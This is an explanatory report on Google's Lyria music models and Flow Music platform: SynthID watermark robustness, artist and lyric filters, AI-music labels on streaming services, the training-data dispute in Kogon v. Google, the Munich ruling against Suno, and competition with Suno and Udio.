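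Averaged over all the distortions that listeners could hear but would accept, the four systems recovered the full message from music between 49% and 78% of the time. Retraining raised one system's rate from 49% to 79%, but it did not solve the hardest case, compression by neural networks. Özer and colleagues see a basic conflict between watermarking and compression, because a watermark adds information that people can't hear, and a compressor is designed to discard such information.

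Re-recording a song, such as by capturing it from a loudspeaker with a phone, adds noise and room echo. In the Sony test, all four systems handled background noise well, but echo badly affected some. A re-recorded song may therefore keep its watermark, but not reliably.

Building the mark into the music may work better than adding it afterwards. In *MusicMark*, Yun, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to include the mark while it removes noise from the latent. They compared this with a version of AudioSeal, which adds its mark afterwards, trained on the same music and distortions. After a range of alterations, they could recover the full message from the built-in mark 87% of the time, against 40% for the added one. Accuracy in detecting whether a mark was present differed much less, at 99% against 95%. Listeners rated the marked songs about as highly as unmarked ones. The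 researchers were testing their own method, but the result matters for Google because SynthID's mark appears to be added afterwards.

### Blocked requests and checks on finished songs

According to Google's developer guide, prompt filters block requests for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. Constantin noted that these two prohibitions closely match what a Munich court found Suno liable for in July, though Google has not linked the filters to the ruling. Voices are already a sensitive subject for Google because the musicians suing it have made claims about voiceprints as well as removed ownership data.

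Users may still name an artist, but Google wrote that Gemini treats the name as "broad creative inspiration" and makes a track with a similar style or mood. A request for a famous singer's style should therefore work, but not a request for the singer's voice. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because a distinctive voice is often a large part of a singer's style. Filtering names also doesn't catch a description like Pearl's, which detailed Black Midi's style without naming the band.

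Filters also check finished songs against existing content. This can catch a song that is close to an existing one even if the user never asked for that. Google hasn't explained how the comparison works. One common method is fingerprinting, in which software computes a compact summary of a recording and looks for similar summaries in a database. Google's YouTube already uses a system called Content ID to match uploads against recordings from rights holders, but Google hasn't said whether Lyria's filters use it.

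If such a filter compares a new song with $N$ recordings, and each comparison has a chance $q$ of a false match, the expected number of false matches is $Nq$. With 100 million recordings and a chance of one in ten million, each new song would produce ten false matches on average. A stricter threshold reduces that number but lets more near-copies through. Fingerprints of recordings may also miss a familiar melody when a new voice sings it over different instruments.

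Google admits that its approach "might not be foolproof" and invites people to report songs that may violate their rights. Google DeepMind asked specialists outside the development team to look for weaknesses in Lyria 3, but did not publish how often they got past the filters or obtained a near-copy. Google describes these rules for the Gemini app and the API. Flow Music uses the same models, so its filters are probably similar.

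### Labels on streaming services

One objection to SynthID is that listeners can't hear the watermark. Nothing in the sound of a Flow Music song on a playlist reveals that AI made it, and few people will upload a song to a detector before listening to it. Google's defenders can reply that a streaming service can check each upload and display a label.

YouTube is best placed to do this because Google owns both it and SynthID. On 14 October 2026, YouTube Music began labeling songs made primarily with generative AI, according to Bonk's *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content* (2026). The label appears on the player page, and tapping it shows how the creators used AI. Music partners can declare a song fully AI-generated, partly AI-generated or free of generative AI, and YouTube also uses its own detection tools, according to Сизов's *YouTube Music запускає нові лейбли, оскільки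 ШІ музика заполонила стрімінгові платформи* (2026). Pitch correction such as Auto-Tune doesn't count as generative AI. A filter for hiding AI music is still in development, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026).

PPC Land reported in September that YouTube automatically adds an AI label when it detects a SynthID mark, and that the uploader can't change the label. If the new music labels work the same way, YouTube should label most unaltered songs from Flow Music. YouTube does not seem to have confirmed that they do.

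Other services need access to a detector that can handle their volume. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. At Gemini's limit of ten checks a day, checking one day's tracks would take almost 25 years. Google is developing a detection service for organizations, and InfoQ (2026) reported early access to it in May, but none of the testers that PPC Land names is a music service.

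Deezer instead uses its own software, which identifies AI music whether or not it carries a watermark. The company excludes these tracks from automated recommendations and editorial playlists, and withholds royalties for fraudulent plays. The tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening, and up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, Constantin reported. Such software infers AI involvement from the sound and can be wrong. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that detection lags behind generation, and that songs mixing human and AI-made parts are especially hard to detect.

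Spotify has AI labels and a spam filter, and Apple Music planned to introduce labels by the end of 2026. Tidal has banned AI music, according to Europa Press' *IA en las plataformas de 'streaming' musical* (2026). In July, a coalition led by the record-industry bodies RIAA and IFPI proposed two standard labels, one for fully AI-generated music and one for AI-assisted, according to Clubic's *Des labels IA bientôt sur Spotify, Apple Music et les plateformes* (2026).

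So far, these systems miss songs that should be easy to catch. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, reported that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue had no label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube. Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, wrote that the leaked report came from a major record label and that some of the unlabeled tracks had millions of plays. Record labels compete with AI music and have an interest in finding such failures, but these artists were already publicly known to be AI. A smaller test, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026), found no label on nine YouTube uploads by acts that the press had reported as AI-made. This evidence is weaker because Token Runner had no labeled song to check its method against, and YouTube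 had started adding labels only two weeks earlier.

Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and 80% wanted labels on all AI music, including AI-assisted songs (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Among streaming users, 74% didn't think their playlists contained any fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's internal data suggest that 57% of people have some in theirs.

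European law may make detection easier for streaming services. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio in a form that software can read. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, which should include Lyria 3.5, this duty began on 2 December. Google has signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for at least two layers of marking, although the company's Lyria guide mentions only SynthID. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work across systems, which could let a streaming service check for several companies' marks at once.

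## Where the training music came from, and the lawsuit over it

Google has not published a list of the music it used to train Lyria. In the blog post that launched Lyria 3, two Google product managers wrote only that the company had "been very mindful of copyright and partner agreements". According to *Google Defends AI Training Rights Through YouTube Terms in Music Copyright Lawsuit*, a spokesperson said Google had trained the model on music it was entitled to use under its "terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law".

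Those three grounds cover different music. The terms of service are the contract people accept when they upload to YouTube. Partner agreements are YouTube's deals with record companies, publishers and distributors. "Applicable law" could include copying that needs no permission, which in the United States mainly means fair use. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Reports that call Lyria's training data "licensed" therefore claim more than Google did. Some of it could be unlicensed music that Google believes it may legally copy, and the company has not said how much falls under each ground.

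Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube* noted in March that Google had not specified how it trained Lyria 3. In June, Google declined to tell The Verge whether it trains Lyria on YouTube videos, according to Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026). When The Decoder asked about the training data for Lyria 3.5, Google "didn't immediately respond". The spokesperson's statement was about Lyria 3, so it may not apply to Lyria 3.5.

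The partner agreements are private, and some may restrict training rather than allow it. Lucian Grainge, chief executive of Universal Music Group, told investors that the company's renewed deal with YouTube included "really important guardrails" on generative AI. In January 2024, Billboard reported, citing four unnamed sources, that Google had trained on major-label recordings before it asked the labels for permission. The report came two years before Lyria 3, and Google may have signed agreements or changed its training data since then.

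### Two papers and one misleading figure

News reports about Lyria 3 often mention 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music. The pairing comes from the opening paragraph of Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm wrote for a group of independent musicians suing Google. The complaint combines figures from two research papers, each about a different model.

The 44 million clips belong to MuLan, the network that gives a piece of music and its description similar numbers. In 2022, Google's researchers gathered about 50 million music videos from the internet, cut a 30-second clip from each, and kept the 44 million that a filter recognized as music. Their total length is

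$$\frac{44{,}000{,}000 \times 30}{3{,}600} \approx 367{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

The 280,000 hours belong to MusicLM, which Google's researchers trained on five million clips the following year. Those clips were much longer, averaging

$$\frac{280{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{5{,}000{,}000} \approx 202 \text{ seconds}$$

or 3 minutes and 22 seconds, about the length of a song. If 44 million clips really made up 280,000 hours, they would average 23 seconds each, which is shorter than the clips the MuLan researchers cut.

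| | MuLan (2022) | MusicLM (2023) | Lyria 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Matches music with text | Generates music | Generates songs |
| Clips | About 44 million | 5 million | Not published |
| Total length | About 367,000 hours | 280,000 hours | Not published |
| Average clip | 30 seconds | About 3 min 22 s | Not published |

Adding the two totals together would not help either, because the researchers may have taken both sets from the same pool of recordings.

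The allegation is about 280,000 hours of recorded music in general, including the plaintiffs' songs. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) made the error worse by describing it as 280,000 hours "of the artists' music", which would mean that ten people had recorded 32 years of continuous music.

Neither paper describes Lyria 3's data. Later in the complaint, Loevy & Loevy distinguish the two figures and allege only "on information and belief" that Google trained Lyria on even more. Lawyers use that phrase for something their clients suspect but can't yet document. The suspicion is plausible because developers usually train newer models on more data, but DeepMind trained Magenta RealTime on 190,000 hours, fewer than Google used for MusicLM.

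The papers are better evidence of Google's methods. For MuLan, the researchers paired the clips with video titles, tags, descriptions, comments and the titles of 171 million playlists. This text often included the names of artists and songs. Google also published AudioSet, a list of more than two million short clips from YouTube videos with labels for the sounds in them, and it labeled over a million of the videos as music. By 2022, Google had the tools to turn online video into training data and had done so repeatedly. That makes it more plausible that DeepMind used YouTube for Lyria, but it doesn't prove this or show which songs DeepMind used.

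### Who sued, and how ProducerAI comes into the case

Ten musicians and one band's company filed *Kogon v. Google* in a federal court in Chicago on 6 March 2026, ten days after Google announced that it was taking over ProducerAI. They want to represent a much larger class of musicians. Sam Kogon is a singer and songwriter in New York. David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter, sings and writes for the R&B band Attack the Sound. Magnus Fiennes composes for film and television, including 15 seasons of the BBC series *Death in Paradise*, and has written or produced for Shakira and the Spice Girls. The other musicians are the Atlanta producer Michael Mell, the father-and-son duo Stan and James Burjek, and the four members of the Chicago band Directrix.

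All of the plaintiffs except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio. According to Bloomberg Law, Google was the fourth AI developer the group had sued.

The musicians' main complaint is economic. Kogon and Fiennes earn part of their income from synchronization licensing, in which producers pay to use music in films, programs and advertisements. These buyers look for a certain mood, genre, tempo and length, all of which a Lyria user can specify in a prompt. Loevy & Loevy argue that Lyria 3's 30-second clips already compete for use in advertisements and podcasts, and that ProducerAI extends the competition to full songs and custom work.

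The musicians also argue in the complaint that ProducerAI gives false ownership information by displaying a user's account name beside each song and telling users that they "own" the result. They note that ProducerAI's privacy notice mentions voiceprints. The startup's own FUZZ models do not appear in the musicians' summary of their claims, so any legal risk that Google may have taken on with those models is separate from this case.

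| Claim | What the musicians allege |
|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | Google copied their recordings, compositions and lyrics, and reused the copies for each version of Lyria |
| Contributory and vicarious infringement | Google helps users make infringing songs and profits from them |
| Removed or false ownership data | Google stripped artist names, titles and identification codes, and attaches users' names to the songs that Lyria makes |
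| Circumvention | Google bypassed technical protections on other companies' platforms |
| False endorsement and advertising | Google uses artists' identities to shape songs, and misleads the public about Lyria's sources |
| Voiceprints | Google measured their voices without written consent |
| Right of publicity | Google used their voices and identities commercially |

The musicians also bring claims under Illinois consumer law and for unjust enrichment.

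The plaintiffs try to show that Google knew the risks, partly because a deliberate infringer can owe far higher damages. Google at first withheld MusicLM from the public, citing concerns that included the misappropriation of creative work. According to a Business Insider story that the plaintiffs' lawyers cite, it later shelved another music tool, Orca, over copyright. Four researchers whom Google credited on the first Lyria left to found Udio, which the record companies sued in 2024. This history makes it hard to argue that Google overlooked the legal question, but Google could have known that the practice was disputed and still sincerely believed it was legal.

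### The YouTube license

Google (2026) asked the court on 8 June to dismiss the whole case "with prejudice", which would prevent the musicians from filing the same claims again. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Google therefore didn't have to say whether it had used the songs. Its lawyers called the allegation an "unsupported hypothesis" and argued that YouTube's terms would have permitted the training anyway.

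The license argument runs as follows:

1. Each musician accepted YouTube's terms of service in order to put music on the platform.
2. The terms give YouTube and its affiliates a worldwide, royalty-free license to use uploaded content, including by reproducing it and making derivative works.
3. The affiliates include Google, as another company in the Alphabet group.
4. Copyright owners can't sue a company for doing what they licensed it to do.
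5. The license covers training Lyria.

The dispute is mainly about the last step. As Google quotes them, the 2008 and 2012 terms license use "in connection with" the business of YouTube and its affiliates. Taken literally, that covers nearly anything Alphabet does, including selling a music generator. The musicians anticipated this argument in their complaint, writing that a "terms-of-service provision is not a training license". They say artists upload music for YouTube to host, promote and monetize, and never agreed to supply a competitor.

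The license's wording favors Google, since it contains no obvious exception for AI. The musicians can fairly reply that nobody accepting YouTube's terms in 2008 would have expected Google to build a product that replaces them. Google cites two cases that courts dismissed based on YouTube's terms, *Enhanced Athlete v. Google* (2020) and *Business Casual v. YouTube* (2022). Neither was about training an AI model, so Judge Sunil Harjani, who has the Chicago case, would have to extend their reasoning to cover it.

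Even a broad license covers only music that someone with the necessary rights gave to YouTube, so a fan who posts someone else's song can't license it to Google. Google's lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs uploaded their files directly, but the complaint is less clear. Directrix sends its music to streaming services through the distributor EmuBands, which may have its own contract with YouTube. The paragraph on where Mell distributes music lists Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon, Pandora and Tidal, but not YouTube, although the lawyers state elsewhere that all the plaintiffs' works are on YouTube.

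The musicians suspect that Google trained on files from Content ID, whose database contains more than 50 million reference files. Rights holders provide these files so that YouTube can detect unauthorized copies, and most are useful for training because they are full-length recordings. If Google did train on them, the judge might need to examine the Content ID agreements as well as the ordinary terms of service.

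The license is the only ground Google's motion gives for dismissing the direct copying claims of six of the eleven plaintiffs: Kogon, Fiennes, Woulard, the two Burjeks and Attack the Sound's company. Google did not argue fair use, which usually depends on evidence that the parties exchange later. If Judge Harjani rejects the license argument, or decides that he needs more facts to judge it, the central claim of direct copying will go ahead even if Google wins on everything else.

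### Whether Google used these particular songs

The musicians have not identified any song they know Google used. They rely on the fact that their music was on YouTube while Google was developing Lyria.

A simple calculation shows why they might still be right. Suppose that Google trained on a randomly chosen tenth of the music on YouTube. The chance that it used at least one of an artist's 20 songs would be

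$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The one-tenth figure is invented, and real training sets aren't random samples. But an artist with a sizable catalog could reasonably suspect Google of using some of it without being able to name the song. Only Google knows which recordings it used, and a dismissal would let it keep that information private. If the case survives the motion to dismiss, the musicians can demand the information in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

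Google won on a similar point in September 2025, when Judge Eumi Lee in California dismissed claims about ten of its AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Lee let other infringement claims proceed. In the Chicago case, Google repeatedly raises the lack of evidence but doesn't make it a separate ground for dismissing the copying claims.

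It has a simpler objection to five of the plaintiffs. US copyright owners must generally register a work before they sue over it, and Mell and the members of Directrix had not completed their registrations when they filed. They wrote that they had applied or soon would. The objection is strong, but the musicians can register their work and bring their claims again unless the judge dismisses them permanently.

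### Removed names and missing injuries

US law forbids anyone from removing copyright management information, such as the artist's name or the title, if they know or should know that this will aid copyright infringement. The musicians say Google's training software kept the music and discarded this information, including the ISRC, a code that identifies each recording.

Google's broadest argument is that the musicians lack standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, because they have not shown a concrete injury. Its lawyers wrote that the musicians identify neither an infringing song from Lyria nor a sale lost because of the missing data. A New York court dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI for lack of standing in 2024. But a California judge let YouTube creators sue ByteDance over its training of video models, finding that they had plausibly alleged an injury, according to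 Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

Google also argues that the musicians don't specify what information each file contained. It adds that the law covers only identical copies, whereas the musicians describe software that cut songs into clips and turned the clips into tokens. This last argument may be weaker than it looks, because the musicians also allege that Google copied their works in full before processing them, and a complete copy without its artist's name could be identical in every relevant way.

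The musicians may have the most trouble proving intent, which requires showing Google knew that removing the names would encourage or conceal infringement. Models are trained on numbers that represent sound, so software might drop the names simply because they aren't needed for training. Google's lawyers also point to Lyria's output filters and Content ID as signs that the company tries to prevent infringement.

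Google argues that when ProducerAI displays a user's name on a new song, it doesn't falsify anyone else's information. That is persuasive if the song really is new. The musicians' claim about the names therefore depends on finding a Lyria song that copies one of theirs, and they have not presented one so far.

Google treats the circumvention claim as almost absurd, because the musicians gave their files to YouTube, which Google owns. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that in April Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed Sony to pursue its claim that Udio had evaded YouTube's protections against copying. Unlike Udio, Google doesn't have to get past those protections. However, the musicians accuse Google of bypassing controls on "third-party platforms", and its access to YouTube doesn't answer that accusation. Google's better reply is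 that the musicians don't name any tool it used.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

The musicians accuse Google of contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. They argue that Google is responsible when users make songs that copy protected music. They filed their complaint on 6 March, and on 25 March the Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win.

The case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, was about an internet provider whose customers had shared pirated music. The court held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A plaintiff can show this by proving that the provider either induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) describes the decision as tightening the rules and reports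 that Google changed its defense in another case because of it.

Google argues that the musicians allege neither kind of intent, and it is probably right. Google advertises Lyria for original songs and filters requests for particular voices and protected lyrics, and the musicians mostly accuse it of filtering imperfectly. But Lyria creates audio rather than carrying customers' files as an internet provider does, so a plaintiff could argue that the company running the model makes the copy itself. *Cox* would matter less under that theory, because the Supreme Court was deciding when a company is liable for someone else's infringement.

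The decision also doesn't affect the main accusation, that Google unlawfully copied songs to train Lyria, because any such copying would have happened before any user typed a prompt.

Google also points to a limit on sound recording copyright that would apply even if users had infringed. This copyright protects only the recorded sounds, so an imitation does not infringe it, however close. The musicians would have to show that Lyria reproduced audio from one of their recordings. But a song's melody and lyrics have a separate copyright, which a newly generated performance can infringe.

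### False endorsement and what Google tells customers

The musicians argue that when someone makes a song by typing an artist's name, listeners may think the artist approved it. Google responds that the musicians have not identified any such song or any listener who was confused. It also argues that the musicians' voices are not well known enough for the public to recognize.

This argument leaves less famous musicians with weaker protection than a star would have, but it is likely to succeed. False endorsement falls under trademark law, which protects names and other signs that buyers use to identify who stands behind a product. A voice that few listeners recognize can't easily serve that purpose. Fiennes is successful, but mainly as a composer, and composing doesn't make a person's voice familiar.

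The musicians' false advertising claim is more relevant to the training data. They say Google misled the public by claiming a right to use all of Lyria's training music, by calling the model a tool for original expression, and by suggesting that its filters meaningfully check for conflicts with existing rights. Google argues that the musicians can't connect any of these statements to a sale they lost. They would indeed have to show that a customer such as a film producer chose Lyria because Google had promised that its data was lawful, and would otherwise have paid one of them. Google doesn't disclose the music's sources to defend the first statement.

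### Voiceprints and the comparison with Magenta RealTime

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, an unusually strict law on biometric data, requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting their voiceprint. The act doesn't define "voiceprint." Google uses a dictionary definition, under which a voiceprint measures a voice to identify the speaker.

The musicians argue that Google "could not have built" a model that sings realistically without creating numerical representations of human voices. This is partly right technically, because an encoder has to preserve much of what makes a singer sound distinctive for a decoder to rebuild the song. But an MP3 file also preserves a recognizable voice, and hardly anyone would call it a voiceprint. The musicians need to show that Google's representations could identify a particular singer, and Google says the musicians have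 not described any step that would do this.

Harjani has already decided a similar question in a company's favor. In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a user argued that software for recognizing known images must have scanned the faces in uploaded photos. The software reduced each photo to a code called a hash. Harjani dismissed the claim because creating a unique code for a photo doesn't necessarily involve measuring anyone's face. Google argues that a model can likewise learn what singers sound like without measuring anyone's voice for identification.

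The musicians' most specific piece of evidence was ProducerAI's privacy notice, which warned users that "the models may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google replied that this applies to recordings that users upload and has nothing to do with the plaintiffs' songs, which is a fair reading. The notice shows that Google considered voiceprints a possibility for one of the platform's features, but it doesn't describe how DeepMind trained Lyria.

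Google's argument from Magenta RealTime is less convincing. In the motion's introduction, its lawyers wrote that a public model "sharing Lyria's architecture" contains no trace of voiceprints, and attributed the point to the musicians' allegations. Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* reported the shared architecture as Google's statement. Later in the motion, the lawyers more precisely called Magenta RealTime an "open-weights cousin" of Lyria RealTime, again citing the complaint. Lyria RealTime is the live model, not the one that made songs in Gemini and ProducerAI.

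According to DeepMind's published descriptions, Magenta RealTime predicts tokens in order, whereas Lyria 3 removes noise from latents, so their designs appear to differ. DeepMind also trained Magenta RealTime on mostly instrumental stock music, so it would be a poor place to look for singers' voiceprints even if the designs matched. Finding no voiceprints in Magenta RealTime is therefore very weak evidence that Lyria 3 has none.

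The musicians made the same mistake first. In their complaint, they say all of Google's music models use one method, in which software turns recordings into tokens and a language model learns to predict them. That fits MusicLM, but not the diffusion design described on Lyria 3's model card, which they cite elsewhere. Google was entitled to answer the facts as the musicians presented them, so both sides debated a training process that differs from the one DeepMind has published for Lyria 3.

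The musicians bring a related claim under Illinois' right of publicity law, which now also covers "digital replicas", AI-generated imitations that a reasonable person would take for a particular individual. Google argues that it doesn't distribute such recordings to the general public, because Lyria sends each song only to the user who requested it. That argument fits the Gemini app better than ProducerAI. Earlier in the same motion, Google's lawyers repeated the musicians' description of ProducerAI as a platform for "creating, sharing, and publishing" music. But the musicians would still need a recording that a reasonable person would take for one of them.

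Google concedes in a footnote that the YouTube license does not cover the voiceprint claim, because Illinois requires separate written consent. But it argues that federal copyright law overrides the claim, since the musicians are really objecting to the use of recordings they had licensed. If Harjani accepts this argument, most of the other state claims could fail too.

### Where the case stands

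Harjani scheduled the first status hearing for 26 May, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Sunil R. Harjani assigned Kogon v. Google* (2026). Google filed its motion two weeks later. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case as active on 29 August, with no outcome marked. It is unclear whether Harjani has ruled since then.

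The press does not seem to have covered the musicians' formal reply to the motion either. Their known answer to the license argument is in the complaint, which they filed before Google made that argument. They would probably add that a judge should not decide the scope of a contract before seeing how Google obtained the files.

A mixed result seems most likely. The claims about endorsement and contributory infringement look vulnerable, and Harjani's earlier ruling gives Google a good chance on the voiceprint claims. The direct copying claims are harder to predict because they depend heavily on one clause in YouTube's terms. Harjani could also dismiss some claims but let the musicians rewrite them, so they could add registrations or examples from Lyria.

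### The Munich ruling against Suno

On 31 July 2026, before any decision by Harjani was known, the Munich Regional Court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, had brought the case. Constantin called the ruling the first of its kind in Europe. It is not final, and Suno can appeal.

The court found that Suno's model had memorized the works in the case, meaning that it could reproduce them from its internal settings. Versions of the model were on servers in Germany, and the court treated the memorized works as copies located there. European law has a text and data mining exception that lets companies copy works to analyze them for patterns, but the court held that it didn't cover works that remained in the finished model.

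Suno argued that users were responsible for infringing songs because they wrote the complex prompts that produced them. The court disagreed and held Suno responsible. The argument would have a better chance in the United States, at least against a claim of contributory infringement, because *Cox* requires proof that the defendant intended the infringement.

In the most far-reaching part of its decision, the court asserted authority over training outside Europe, did its own analysis of US fair use, and concluded that fair use did not protect Suno. It prohibited Suno from training on the works, keeping them in its model, and offering the trained models in Germany. Constantin reported that the order also refers to copying inside the United States. However, the German court's view of fair use doesn't bind American judges, including Harjani.

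Google could face a similar lawsuit because it offers Lyria to Gemini users worldwide. Training the model in the United States would not necessarily protect the company. But a plaintiff would first have to show that Lyria had memorized specific works, and the musicians in Chicago have offered no example of this. DeepMind says it removed duplicate recordings from Lyria 3's training data. This should reduce memorization, because models are more likely to memorize what they process many times.

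Google's output filters can stop a copied song from reaching a user, but under the Munich court's reasoning, a memorized work inside the model is already an infringing copy. The filters would also make memorization harder for an outsider to prove, because the usual way to prove it is to get the model to reproduce the work. If a court did find a memorized song, Google might have to retrain Lyria or stop offering it in Germany, because engineers can't delete one song from a trained model as they would delete a file.

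Google could defend itself by citing YouTube's terms and its agreements with rights holders, which Suno could not do. The terms might protect Google less in Germany than in Chicago. German courts tend to read copyright licenses narrowly, and if the contract doesn't specify a use, they ask what use the parties had in mind. Songwriters who belong to GEMA also generally assign it their online rights, so a member who uploads a song may not be able to license the composition to YouTube. Google would then need to rely on its own agreement with GEMA. YouTube has had one since 2016, years before Lyria, and Google has not said whether it covers training.

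## How the platform competes and reaches musicians

Flow Music's main rivals are Suno and Udio. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in 2024. Settlements in some of those suits have changed what Suno and Udio can offer, so the three platforms now differ in rights as well as sound.

### Money and users

In November 2025, Suno raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion and reported $200 million in annual revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's story on the ProducerAI deal. The startup Google bought had raised $4 million. On 25 February 2026, the day after Google's announcement, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, reported 2 million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year), according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. That works out to about $12.50 a month per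 subscriber.

In June, Suno raised another $400 million at a $5.4 billion valuation. The Decoder reported that it had about 200 employees and planned to grow its staff by up to 70% by the end of the year. One of its investors, Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, makes songs for her son on Suno because she enjoys it, and Lazarus (2026) wrote in Fortune that this was essentially why she backed the company. She is betting that millions of people will pay to make music they never plan to release.

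Udio is smaller, with about 3.3 million monthly users early in the year, according to *Gemini's Music Generator*. The company doesn't appear to have published its revenue.

Google has published no usage figures for Flow Music, but the available signs suggest a small audience. The iPhone app had 32 ratings by early June, a few weeks after Google announced it. In July, Pearl wrote that the platform "hasn’t really set the world on fire". A review of 1,551 AI-made recordings found that Suno had produced more than 90% of the most popular AI tracks on streaming services, leaving under 10% for all other generators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*. Each sign is weak, since most early users were probably on the website and many songs never reach a streaming service, but no public evidence suggests a large audience.

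### How Suno and Udio obtained rights

Universal and Warner settled with Udio and agreed to build licensed AI music platforms with it. Udio also has licenses from Merlin, which represents independent labels, and from the publisher Kobalt. In return, Udio gave up downloads, and it offered none when rgb.ir compared the platforms in August. Universal favors a "walled garden", a service where fans can remix songs by participating artists and share the results with other users, but can't download them. Universal and Udio were still developing their joint platform in September, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

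Suno kept its song generator. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Suno bought Warner's concert-listings service, Songkick, as part of the deal. The music company BMG reached an agreement with Suno in August 2026 that covers Suno's past use of BMG's recordings and songs. In *Introducing v6*, published on 9 September, Shulman (2026) presented new models developed with these partners and wrote that Suno would retire all its earlier ones.

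Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) that the company trained v6 on licensed Warner music and its own users' data. He said Suno built v6 from the ground up but also used technical lessons and listener preferences from its earlier models. The new model is therefore on firmer legal ground than its predecessors, though it still benefits from work on models whose training the record companies dispute. Suno shares revenue with rights holders on undisclosed terms.

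Since 3 September, Suno has also limited Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads a month and Premier subscribers to 60, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). It sets no cap for people working in Suno Studio, its browser-based digital audio workstation.

Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026) gives a convincing explanation of why Universal settled with Udio but is still suing Suno. Udio agreed to replace its general song generator with walled-garden remixes, which can't leave the platform, whereas Suno wants to offer both. Universal's next deal, with ElevenLabs, fits this pattern. *Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs Announce Multi-Year Strategic Agreement* (Hinkle, 2026) describes a platform for remixing and combining tracks by participating artists. Universal seems to care about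 where AI songs can be distributed as well as about being paid for training.

Google has a large direct competitor in Suno, which still generates music from scratch. *Gemini's Music Generator* wrongly reported that Suno had also settled with Universal and that neither Suno nor Udio still generated music this way.

### The suits that remain open

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno in Massachusetts. Suno admits that it "obtained audio data from YouTube" for training and argues that this was fair use. On 25 August the labels added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's technical protections, and they want $2,500 per violation. The claim could also weaken Suno's main defense, because a judge in an earlier case against Anthropic said that fair use fails if a developer gets its training material from illegal sources. Suno denies that its copying from YouTube was unlawful.

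A week earlier, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV had refused to let the labels add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, so the ceiling for 560 recordings is

$$560 \times \$150{,}000 = \$84 \text{ million}$$

Suno could pay that from the money it raised in June. The extra recordings would have added about $9.2 billion, well over the company's valuation. Courts rarely award the maximum when the total is that large, but the order removed the threat this case posed to Suno's survival.

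Sony has not settled with Udio either. On 20 July it filed a new suit naming more than 30,000 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*. The music publisher Round Hill sued Suno in August. Besides the German case it lost in July, Suno faces claims from songwriters' collecting societies in Denmark and Canada. Musicians led by Jason Isbell have also brought a claim accusing Suno of exploiting their names and voices.

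None of the three largest record companies seems to have sued Google over Lyria, although independent musicians have. The labels have long-standing agreements with YouTube that may cover some AI uses. They also earn money from YouTube, so suing Google could be costly for them. Suno had no such relationship with the labels to protect it from a lawsuit.

| | Suno | Udio | Flow Music |
|---|---|---|---|
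| Funding | More than $400 million raised in June 2026, at a $5.4 billion valuation | No recent figure | Google owns it; price undisclosed |
| Users | Over 2 million paid; more than 100 million people have tried it | About 3.3 million a month in early 2026 | Not published |
| Main product | New songs | Moving to remixes of licensed songs | New songs, instruments and effects |
| Downloads | 20 or 60 songs a month on paid plans; no cap in Studio | None | Every plan |
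| Claimed basis for training | Licenses for v6; fair use for earlier models | Licenses for its new platform | YouTube terms, partner agreements and applicable law |
| Open suits by major labels | Universal and Sony | Sony | None known |

### What musicians can do on each platform

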